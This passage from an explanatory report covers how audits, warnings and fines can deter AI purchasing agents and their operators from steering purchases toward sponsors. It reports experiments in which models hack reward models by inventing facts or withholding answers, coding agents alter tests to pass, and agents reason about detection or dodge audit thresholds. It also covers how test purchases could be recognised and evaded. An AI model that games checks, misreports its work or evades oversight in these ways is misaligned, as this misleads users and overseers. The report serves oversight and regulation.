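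The models learned to do whatever the reward model scored highly. One reward model scored confident detail too highly, and models trained with it invented facts in 97 to 100 percent of answers about things that do not exist, such as fictitious laws and novels. Another gave high scores to displays of diligence, and models trained with it left between 67 and 98 percent of factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. This suggests that a purchasing agent trained on commissions could learn to steer purchases towards sponsors without being instructed to.

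Wang and colleagues then audited some of the answers during training. An audit replaced the reward model's score with the answer's true score, minus a fine if the answer's rent exceeded a set tolerance. Unaudited answers kept the reward model's score. The researchers tried audit probabilities of 2, 5 and 20 percent, and lowered the fine as the probability rose so that the product of the two stayed the same.

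Two AI judges from an unrelated model family measured the results by comparing the final model's answers with those it gave before this training. A win rate of 50 percent would mean no improvement.

| Audits | Size of fine | Win rate | Share of score improvement that was rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% at random | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% at random | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% at random | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
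| 5% at random, without fines | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| Targeted, about 8% | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| Every answer given its true score | 0 | 75.7% | None |

Frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones. The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit probability (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 6.5 points). Auditing 2 percent of answers was barely better than auditing none. Most of the improvement came between 2 and 5 percent, but three training runs at each rate are too few to show where the benefit levels off.

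### Why this differs from Becker's prediction

In Becker's model, a risk-neutral offender knows the odds of an audit and responds to the average punishment, so all three audit rates should deter equally. An AI model in training is not given those odds and is updated only on the answers in each batch.

Each batch in this experiment contained 512 answers, so at a rate of 2 percent the researchers audited about 10 of them. They had set the tolerance so that a tenth of answers exceeded it before training, which means that at first only about one answer per batch would have received a fine. That fine was very large, and the model's next adjustment depended heavily on the content of that one answer. At 20 percent, about ten answers per batch would have received much smaller fines, which gives a steadier signal. Wang and colleagues think this explains part of the difference.

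Becker's risk-loving offenders also respond more to probability than to severity, but here the cause is noisy learning rather than a taste for risk.

More frequent audits also replace more of the reward model's scores with true ones, which could improve the answers even without fines. In a test at a 5 percent audit rate, true scores alone raised the win rate by 1.4 points, while true scores and fines together raised it by 4.3, so the fines seem to account for most of the gain. The researchers did not run the same test at 20 percent, where true scores made up four times as much of the training signal.

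The last column of the table is closer to Becker's prediction, since audits at 2 and 5 percent both cut the rent share by about half. But the researchers calculated that share from the same true scores they had used in training, so the judges' comparisons are a better test.

### Random and targeted audits in training

In the targeted version, the researchers audited an answer whenever the reward model scored it much higher than a second reward model did. This raised the win rate by 0.26 percentage points per thousand audits, almost the same as the 0.28 points from random audits at a 5 percent rate.

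Random audits become less efficient at higher rates, however. At 20 percent, they used 2.4 times as many audits as the targeted version and achieved a lower win rate. Their advantage is that the number of audits is predictable. The researchers had set the targeting threshold to select 5 percent of answers, but the rate rose to about 8 percent as the two reward models disagreed more during training.

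A model can also learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, as an operator could sell a $99 kettle if checks started at $100. Economists call this behaviour bunching, and look for it in tax data by counting how many people report amounts just under a threshold. With a fixed audit threshold, Wang and colleagues found 3.7 percent more answers just below it than expected, compared with 0.1 percent more under random audits. The confidence interval for the difference just includes zero, so this is weak evidence that the model had learned to avoid audits.

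### Training the auditor as well

In the inspection game, a penalty that deters steering also gives the household less reason to check. The same can happen in training if the auditor is another model that learns from rewards.

Agarwal and colleagues tried to prevent this by training both models together. The solver either wrote a program or declined the task, and the auditor could respond with a test that it predicted the program would fail. The researchers ran every program against a set of correct tests, so they knew which programs were faulty and which of the auditor's objections were justified. Each model's reward depended on what both models did, such as whether the auditor caught or missed a fault in the solver's program. A third system regularly chose between eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had produced good results on separate problems.

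During training, the share of trials in which the solver submitted a faulty program fell from 61.9 percent to 28.6 percent. The best alternative method, which also had an auditor but kept the rewards fixed, ended at 59.8 percent, and a solver trained alone ended at 62.2 percent. Adding an auditor with fixed rewards therefore achieved very little, and adjusting the rewards produced the new method's 52 percent reduction relative to the best alternative.

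The solver avoided some of these mistakes by declining more tasks. On 400 tasks from a different test, it submitted faulty programs 57 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for a version with simple fixed rewards. It also solved fewer tasks. When the researchers rewarded a lone solver for declining, it declined almost everything. They trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

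A purchasing agent punished for poor choices might similarly learn to hand decisions back to the household. If it did so for 30 percent of purchases, after already taking the usual 2 minutes of the household's time, the average time saved would fall from 10 minutes a purchase to 6.4.

Penalties can lead a model to hide its cheating instead of stopping, according to *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026). Gans and Holden (2026), as cited in *Blindfold* (2026), show that random checks deter a self-interested agent only if it cannot know before it acts whether it will be checked.

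### Telling a model that someone will check

A household could tell its agent that someone reviews the agent's purchases. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested a similar warning on AI agents that write code. Each of 20 small tasks came with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The agents had to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, but their instructions also said the work would be accepted when all five tests passed. An agent could pass all five only by cheating, either by changing the tests or by fitting its code to the wrong one.

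In half of the trials, the instructions added that a human auditor would review every change to the files afterwards.

| Model | Cheated without the warning | Cheated with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

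The planned analysis covered the first five models and found no statistically significant effect overall. Ozer and Nti added Kimi and Gemini later and treat those results as exploratory. Kimi's rate fell by more than half, so the warning can have a large effect on some models.

DeepSeek and Qwen took the warning into account in their reasoning, but neither cheated noticeably less. Among trials in which the models cheated, the share in which their reasoning mentioned possible detection rose with the warning from 18 to 53 percent for DeepSeek and from 17 to 62 percent for Qwen. In one trial, Qwen altered a test after reasoning that a human auditor would understand why the change was necessary.

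The warning described review as certain but mentioned no punishment. Under the deterrence formula, a check without a sanction deters nobody, so the experiment does not show that DeepSeek and Qwen would ignore a real penalty. GPT-5.6 and Kimi may have responded because the warning gave them a clue about what the user wanted.

Telling the models which instruction took priority worked much better. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests and that the agent should report any conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 trials. Without that sentence, five of the models cheated, and those five did so in 88 percent of comparable trials. In the flight experiments, asking for the cheapest acceptable flight also removed most sponsored recommendations, but telling GPT-5.1 to put the customer first often failed.

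A model's account of how it would behave is unreliable. GPT-5.6 rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, but cheated in 86 percent of the coding trials. Asking a purchasing agent whether it would steer purchases is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) planted opportunities to cheat, such as a file containing another job candidate's work, in a wider range of tasks. Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated in 74.6 percent of trials, compared with 62.3 percent for the rest. An agent that has found the planted file has both more reason to suspect a test and more opportunity to cheat, so the difference does not show that suspicion makes agents cheat.

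Phan and colleagues also added "Don't cheat!" to the instructions, without mentioning any check. The average cheating score fell from 47 to 3 percent for GPT-6 Astra, but only from 75 to 59 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A reminder to solve the problem independently raised Gemini's score from 75 to 80 percent.

Telling models about incentives may affect their behavior even less than telling them about checks. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tested two models on personal-assistant tasks and found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on their success rates. Su also reports that a system of rewards and audits greatly reduced cheating, but this was in a simulation whose agents were designed to respond to incentives.

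### Sanctions in a simulated town

Ozer and Nti compared a warning with no warning but did not vary how likely the review was. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, came closer to varying a stated checking rate. In their simulated town, ten agents running on the same Grok model could work, vote and talk, but also steal, fight, intimidate one another and burn down buildings. Victims and witnesses could report crimes, and an offender lost points if a report was proven.

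In half the runs, the instructions said that a reported crime "may be proven", and the chance of proof followed Australian police figures, such as 21 percent for theft. In the other half, the instructions said, accurately, that a reported crime was always proven.

| | Proof uncertain | Proof certain |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes by the main offender | 126 | 107 |
| Crimes by the other nine agents | 28 | 11 |
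| Total | 154 | 118 |

The certainty of sanctions seems to have mainly affected the agents that rarely offended. The main offender, an agent called Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

Anchor had instructions to create conflict, and a sanction did not change them. In its reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more conflict. An agent whose operator has told it to favour sponsors is in a similar position, because complaints from the household change nothing until the operator rewrites its instructions.

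However, crime in the town was also profitable. The researchers estimated that an act of intimidation earned 80 points and that a proven report took 210 points from the offender. The agents reported only about a third of crimes, so even if every report had been proven, the offender would have lost an average of only 69 points per crime. By the deterrence formula, the agents would have had to report at least 38 percent of intimidation to make it unprofitable. Anchor's behaviour is therefore consistent with both indifference to punishment and a correct calculation that crime was worthwhile.

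The comparison between the two versions is also uncertain. Each version had only five runs, and the runs with certain proof ranged from 5 to 43 crimes. The wording and the real chance of proof changed together, so either could explain the fall in crimes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite another simulation in which agents committed fewer crimes in one-off decisions when they expected harsher punishment.

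In other runs, software blocked every attempted crime before it took effect, regardless of Anchor's instructions. (Hyland-Wood and colleagues helped design the software, but they registered their plans in advance and published all of the runs.) A payment system can likewise protect a household by blocking purchases above a spending cap or from a banned seller. But it cannot stop ordinary steering this way, because it cannot distinguish a steered purchase from an honest one.

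### How far these results apply to shopping

The explanation for the training results probably applies to shopping, since a purchasing agent trained by reinforcement learning would also learn from a limited sample of scored purchases. To train an agent not to steer, an operator should therefore audit a large share of training purchases and penalise steering mildly. The exact percentages may differ for purchasing agents, because Wang and colleagues' models had 1 to 2 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, and wrote single answers to written requests.

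Purchases are also harder to check than programs. Agarwal and colleagues could run a program and see at once whether it worked, but the household's checks miss half of all steering. If an operator trained its agent using checks like these, steered purchases that passed would keep their high scores, and the agent might learn the kinds of steering that checks rarely catch.

The larger difference is what the trainer wants. Wang and colleagues wanted better answers, and Agarwal and colleagues wanted fewer faulty programs. An operator that earns commissions may be happy for its agent to steer purchases. It has reason to audit its training only if steering costs it money, so the household still has to deter the operator first.

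Suppose the operator trained its agent to maximize profit. If every household checked 10 percent of its purchases, steering would earn nothing on average, but the training data would contain many small gains and a few large losses. This signal would be noisy, but an operator with millions of purchases would have enough data to learn from it. If only one household in ten did so, steering would still be profitable, and training would make the agent steer more.

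The experiments on single tasks are harder to apply to purchases, because the coding agents cheated to get their work accepted, while an agent that steers purchases may be following its operator's instructions. A warning that the household reviews purchases takes seconds to write and may help with some models, but the household should not check less because of it. The household should also tell the agent what to prioritize, such as the lowest total price among products that meet its requirements.

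A warning can also show the operator which households check, so a consumer organisation that wants to know how the operator treats customers in general should leave the warning out.

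## Test purchases and audits by regulators

A household that checks its purchases mostly protects other people, because an operator that treats all its customers alike responds to the average checking rate. Each household therefore does best to leave the checking to others, which economists call free-riding, and if every household does so, nobody checks.

Suppose an operator has 250,000 customers like the household in the example and steers one purchase in ten. Steering earns it an extra $15 million a year and costs its customers $30 million, or $120 each. The operator loses $60 of future profit for each household that notices the steering and leaves. Even if all 250,000 left, it would lose $15 million, the same amount it earns from one year of steering.

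Households can also free-ride on other customers' decisions to leave. If enough others leave to make the operator stop steering, a household gets honest purchases without spending two hours switching to a rival. A publicly exposed operator may therefore lose few customers, even if many hear about the exposure.

A regulator can spread the cost of checking over everyone it protects. Making 300 pairs of test purchases at $100 a pair, including staff time, costs $30,000, or 12 cents per customer. The regulator can also impose a fine, which works whether or not customers are willing to leave.

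### What the law allows and forbids

EU Regulation 2017/2394 requires member states to give their consumer authorities the power to make test purchases, under a cover identity where necessary. The authorities can also demand documents and trace flows of money and data. They need both powers because a test purchase shows what the agent chose and payment records show what the operator earned from it. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives enforcers a similar power to buy products.

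Existing law covers steering in general terms. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), concludes that an agent that steers consumers in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to break the law. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. It says, for example, that a service whose agent finds customers the cheapest deals should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links it has with suppliers.

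The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) holds companies liable for what their agents do, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. But International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the federal government still had no rules of its own on agents that spend money, and that a 40-member industry body governed the payment standard these agents use.

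The European Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act. Its targets include manipulative designs, addictive features and personalisation that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, according to SCL's *European Commission presents 2030 Consumer Agenda* (2025). Commissioner Michael McGrath promised to propose it before the end of 2026 (PL&B's *EU proposal on Digital Fairness Act expected by the end of 2026*, 2026). It is unclear how much the Act would do about steering, because a sales commission can change what an agent buys without exploiting any personal weakness.

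British regulators have gone furthest in dealing with a specific product. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) announced that Meta had made its terms fairer after several weeks of talks. The CMA promised to closely review how Muse works in practice and set up a form for users to report their experiences with AI agents. It did not say whether the review would include test purchases.

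Regulators can make covert purchases without a company's cooperation, which is useful because they cannot count on companies to come forward. The CMA and three other regulators wrote to ministers through their joint forum, the DRCF (2026), about what they expect of companies that launch AI agents. According to Loosemore (2026) in *Latest Agentic Score*, the regulators complained in the letter that some companies had not been consistently early or open in approaching them.

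A bigger gap is that the law rarely explains how to measure steering. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) points out that the EU's Digital Services Act, American advertising rules and China's rules on recommendation algorithms all prohibit some form of manipulation or deception, but none sets a test that a company could pass or fail.

### Choosing the scenarios

The regulator first needs requests for which it knows the right answer. Otherwise the operator can always argue that the expensive product suited the customer better.

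For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar sent trained people posing as ordinary clients to financial advisers in the Boston area. Some of these mystery shoppers described portfolios with an obvious fault, such as money invested in whatever had recently performed well. Others described a diversified, low-fee portfolio that a good adviser would have left largely alone. The advisers often encouraged clients to chase past returns, and they pushed actively managed funds with higher fees even to clients whose portfolios needed no repair.

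The study shows that the advice tended to favour the advisers' own interests. It does not prove that their pay caused this, because the researchers could not change how the advisers were paid. Some advisers may have sincerely believed in active funds.

A regulator could similarly ask a purchasing agent for the cheapest kettle of a named model, or for a flight on a route where one fare is lower and no worse in any other respect. The regulator should also include vaguer requests, such as "a good pushchair", because an operator can more easily steer the purchase when the customer has not specified exactly what they want. For these requests, the regulator needs a comparison that does not depend on knowing the right answer.

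### Changing only the commission

In a paired test, the regulator makes the same request twice and changes only the commission. If the agent switches to the product that pays commission more often than it switches away from it, neither the product's quality nor its place on the page can explain the difference. Wu and colleagues used the same logic in their flight experiment.

A real operator sets its own commissions, so a regulator has to find another way to vary them. There are several, each with a weakness:

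- **Recruit a seller.** A cooperating shop could pay the operator a commission in some randomly chosen weeks and not in others. The operator would see ordinary orders, but prices and stock may change between weeks.
- **Demand a copy of the system.** The regulator could run each request twice on the operator's own software, with the commission switched on and off. This gives the cleanest comparison, but the operator could hand over a version that behaves better than the one its customers use.
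- **Compare sellers.** The regulator could look for identical products sold by shops that do and do not pay commissions. This needs no one's help, but the shops may also differ in delivery or returns.

The regulator could run most of its pairs on the copy, then make a smaller number of covert purchases to see whether the live agent makes the same choices.

### TourMart

Liu's TourMart is a fully simulated example of a paired test. One language model plays a travel company's agent, which is told to maximise commission. It recommends a package of flights and a hotel to a traveller, played by a second model. The same traveller also sees a plain factual message about the package, giving the price, the commission rate and any extras.

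The traveller model rates how well the package fits, how risky it seems, how trustworthy the message seems and how urgent the decision seems. A fixed formula combines these ratings with the price and the traveller's budget to determine whether the traveller accepts. Liu used only packages that the traveller was close to accepting or rejecting, because no message could change the other decisions.

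| Model that played the traveller | Pairs | Accepted only after the sales message | Accepted only after the factual message | Difference in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 143 | 12 | 1 | 7.7 points |
| Llama | 143 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 points |
| Llama, larger sample | 270 | 8 | 0 | 3.0 points |

Only the pairs in which the decision changed provide evidence about the effect. If neither message were more persuasive, each change would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as lopsided as 12 to 1 would then happen about 0.3 percent of the time, so the Qwen result is hard to attribute to chance.

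The first Llama result could not have been statistically significant, because with only five changes even a unanimous result has a 6.25 percent chance of arising by luck (2 × 0.5^5), above the usual limit of 5 percent. For eight out of eight, the chance is 0.8 percent. But Liu ran the larger sample, which also drew on a slightly wider range of packages, after seeing that the smaller one was inconclusive. If a regulator did that, the operator's lawyers would say it had kept testing until it got the answer it wanted. The regulator should decide the number of pairs, and what counts as steering, before it starts.

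The 7.7 points may not measure the effect of the commission, because the two messages differed in style as well as in purpose. An enthusiastic message from an agent with no commission might also have raised acceptance. A better comparison would use the same agent with instructions to serve the traveller. Liu also found that the seller's model refused or hedged in 56 percent of its replies, when the study's limit was 20 percent. When Liu matched the pairs more strictly, there were 409 pairs, and the size of the effect changed.

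TourMart's most important limitation for delegated purchases is that both messages in each pair promoted the same package, so the test misses any steering in the choice of package. A purchasing agent that pays without asking has nobody to persuade, so it would do all its steering through that choice. A regulator can keep TourMart's pairs and its coin-toss test but should record what the agent buys.

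### How many pairs

At least six pairs must change, all in the same direction, to bring the chance of a lucky result below 5 percent. The number of pairs a regulator needs therefore depends on how often the commission changes the agent's choice. To have a 90 percent chance of seeing six changes, assuming they all favour the product that pays, it needs:

- about 115 pairs if the commission changes 8 percent of choices
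- about 310 pairs if it changes 3 percent
- about 930 pairs if it changes 1 percent.

At $100 a pair, even the largest of these tests costs $93,000, which is trivial compared with a gain of $15 million. That would be far too expensive for a household, or for a regulator that wanted to test every small operator each year.

The average can also hide steering that affects only some customers. In TourMart, the difference was 14.5 points when the agent knew most about travellers' preferences. But those results come from only 55 pairs, and there was no difference at the middle level of knowledge. Still, a regulator should not rely on accounts with no purchase history, because the operator knows much more about its regular customers.

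### Proof

A paired test that changes only the commission can show that the commission changed what the agent bought. The operator may reply that it never asked for this and that its model learned the behaviour in training. Under the CMA's guidance, this does not excuse the operator, because a business is responsible for what its agent does and should monitor it. The reply may still reduce the fine, so the regulator should also ask for the agent's instructions, the commission records and any internal tests.

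A duty to disclose makes proof easier because the regulator needs to show only that the operator had a link with a supplier and did not reveal it. One contract and a handful of purchases are enough to show this. But operators may disclose their commissions and still steer purchases, and the labels in Salvi and colleagues' experiment did little to protect buyers.

Regulators that test many operators will also get some false alarms. If a regulator tested 50 honest operators and allowed a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each test, it could expect up to two or three. Repeating each positive test with new pairs would reduce the chance of accusing any one honest operator to at most one in 400.

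### How large the fine must be

The deterrence condition works for a regulator much as it does for a household. Suppose the operator that gains $15 million a year from steering faces a 20 percent chance of an investigation each year, and an investigation has a 60 percent chance of proving the steering. The chance of a fine is then 12 percent a year, so to deter steering the fine must exceed

$15 million ÷ (0.20 × 0.60) = $125 million

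On average, an operator that steered every year would earn $125 million over a little more than eight years before paying a fine.

| Yearly chance of an investigation | Fine needed if the chance of proof is 60% | If it is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500 million | $1 billion |
| 20% | $125 million | $250 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $100 million |

Refunds can replace part of the fine. If the regulator orders the operator to return one year of overcharges, worth $30 million, the fine needs to exceed only $95 million. If the regulator could order refunds for the whole period of steering, it might not need a fine, because after eight years the operator would owe its customers about $250 million, twice what it had earned. Unlike a household's $6 refund, a refund to every customer also covers steering that nobody caught, but the regulator would need records that go back far enough to prove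 the steering.

### What current law permits

The table shows what it would take for the maximum fine to reach $125 million.

| Law | Maximum fine | When it reaches $125 million |
|---|---|---|
| UK consumer law | 10% of worldwide turnover | Turnover of $1.25 billion |
| EU consumer law, in cases that several countries pursue together | At least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned | Turnover of about $3.1 billion in those countries, if the limit is 4% |
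| US law, for breaking an FTC order or certain rules | $53,088 per violation in 2025 | About 2,355 violations |

With a 12 percent chance of a fine, the UK's limit on fines deters steering only if steering brings in less than 1.2 percent of the operator's turnover. That is probably enough for a large technology company whose shopping agent is a small part of its business, but it is not enough for a specialist that depends on commissions. An operator with a turnover of $300 million could be fined at most $30 million. If it earned $15 million from steering, the regulator would have to investigate it in five years out of six to deter it.

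The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice unless the company broke a specific rule or already had formal notice that the practice was illegal. It usually has to obtain an order first and can seek penalties if the company disobeys it. The American limit may therefore not apply to a first deceptive practice, although it looks generous for an operator that has steered 5 million purchases to gain $15 million at $3 each. The Supreme Court also made it harder for the FTC to recover consumers' money in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). An operator not yet under an order may therefore risk little by steering purchases until it is caught.

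Actual fines have been much smaller than the British maximum. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, reports that between April and October 2026 the CMA settled seven cases, imposed fines of just over £11.8 million and ordered £2.3 million in redress. Together, those fines are far below $125 million. They do not show what the CMA would do about steering, since several of the cases concerned online pricing and the companies may have gained little. But an operator that judged its risk by past cases would not expect a nine-figure fine.

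The 20 percent chance of investigation may be optimistic as well. The CMA opened 20 investigations in the first 18 months of its new powers, or about 13 a year, in markets ranging from car parks to heating oil. If ten companies ran purchasing agents in the UK, the CMA would have to devote two of those 13 investigations to them every year to give each company a 20 percent chance of being investigated.

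### Operators that recognise the test

Operators can defeat a test by behaving well only while it lasts. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and cut their pollution until it was over. An AI agent could recognise a test purchase from many clues, such as a new account, a new payment card, a delivery address that many accounts share or a string of returned orders.

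An operator can gain by recognising only some of the test purchases. If it spots half of them and serves them honestly, a commission that changes 3 percent of ordinary choices will change only 1.5 percent of choices in the regulator's tests. The regulator would need about 620 pairs instead of 310.

Test purchases are hardest to recognise when real customers make them, so a regulator could pay ordinary households to make some of its purchases from their own accounts and keep the goods. It could also compare its test purchases with receipts from real customers. If the agent chose sponsored products more often for customers than for testers who made similar requests, the difference would suggest that the operator recognised the testers.

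Operators can also exploit the timing of audits. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that reports a performance figure in each of 12 rounds. The company exaggerates the figure by 5 percentage points, except in rounds when it expects an audit. When it knows the audit dates in advance, none of the five audit policies they test catches it. One policy is to audit every round after finding a large discrepancy, but the audits never find one because the company does not exaggerate in the rounds being audited.

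In simulations, an auditor that kept its four random dates secret caught the company in all 30 runs, whether the company exaggerated every time or tried to guess when to be honest. Random dates did not help if the company learned them. A regulator can therefore announce how many test purchases it will make each year, but it must keep the dates and accounts secret.

Burnat and Davidson's simulated company also evaded audits by reducing the evidence behind its figure. When it based its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000, the auditor's margin of error grew from about 3 points to nearly 10, so an exaggeration of 5 points passed every audit. Requiring at least 500 cases exposed the company at the first audit, although the rule would also flag an honest company with few cases. An operator that supplied the purchase records for its own audit could do the same, so the regulator should set the sample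 size and draw the purchases itself.

The simulation shows only which tricks would work against which kind of audit. Because it has no fines or profits, it does not show which trick a real company would choose or how often companies use such tricks.

### When software flags too much

A regulator could use software to examine millions of purchases instead of testing a few hundred, but the software may find more suspicious purchases than the regulator's staff can review.

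Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a company that can respond to a sanction by redesigning its misconduct, so the regulator must detect it again. For example, a purchasing agent's operator might stop telling its agent to favour sponsors and instead remove cheaper products from the agent's list. In the model, better monitoring makes repeated redesign unprofitable only once the regulator has invested enough. Below that level, extra monitoring may find more violations and create more work without reducing the harm. If the company can use AI to make redesign cheaper, the regulator has to invest even more.

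False alarms make the congestion worse. Suppose the operator has steered 100,000 of a million purchases, and screening software flags half of the steered purchases and 10 percent of the honest ones. That produces 140,000 alarms. A full-time reviewer who spends 8 minutes on each can handle about 14,000 a year.

| Software | Alarms | Steered purchases among the 14,000 reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 140,000 | 5,000 |
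| Finds all steering, with the same false alarm rate | 190,000 | About 7,400 |
| Finds half of the steering, with a false alarm rate of 2% | 68,000 | About 10,300 |

Reducing false alarms from 10 to 2 percent helps the reviewer more than perfect detection would. Jin and colleagues similarly conclude that when human reviewers are scarce, the false alarm rate matters as much as the software's detection rate.

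To prove that an operator steers purchases, the regulator can review a few hundred alarms chosen at random and estimate what share are correct. The backlog of unreviewed alarms matters more when each customer's refund depends on a review. The regulator would therefore do better to estimate the total overcharge from a sample and order the operator to repay it to customers in proportion to what they spent.

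### Random audits or complaints

Most consumer enforcement starts with complaints and other tips. Cochrane writes that the CMA will "act on intelligence", and the CMA's form for users of AI agents will add to that intelligence. Complaints cost the regulator little and are a good way to learn about problems users can see, such as unwanted subscriptions, wrong items and refused refunds.

Steering produces few complaints because, as Salvi and colleagues' experiment suggests, most users never notice it. A regulator that relied on complaints would mostly hear about honest errors. Relying on complaints might even reward companies that steer without leaving traces, since they would attract less attention than honest but clumsy ones.

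Random audits reach operators that nobody complains about. They also let the regulator estimate how common steering is across the market, which it cannot do from complaints. However, most of the effort goes into checking honest operators. Inspectors in Gujarat found fewer extreme polluters through random visits than through visits they chose themselves.

Suppose a regulator can carry out 10 audits a year and oversees 50 operators, five of which steer. If it chooses at random, it will audit one of the five in an average year. If steering operators attract three times as many complaints as honest ones, and the regulator audits operators in proportion to their complaints, it will audit two or three of the five. If complaints are unrelated to steering, using them will work no better than choosing at random.

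But those figures assume a fixed number of steering operators, and operators can respond to how the regulator chooses whom to audit. When all 10 audits are random, every operator faces a 20 percent chance of an audit, and a fine of $125 million is enough to deter a gain of $15 million. If the regulator uses half of its audits to follow up complaints, an operator that keeps its customers from suspecting anything faces only a 10 percent chance, and the fine must rise to $250 million. If the regulator uses all of its audits for complaints, that operator is never audited, so no fine will deter it.

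A regulator that can impose fines large enough to deter misconduct can use many of its audits to follow up complaints. One with a low limit on fines needs to choose more of its audits at random. Both kinds of regulator can use complaints to help decide what to test. If many users report problems with hotel bookings, a regulator can include more hotel bookings in its test scenarios while still choosing the operators by lottery.
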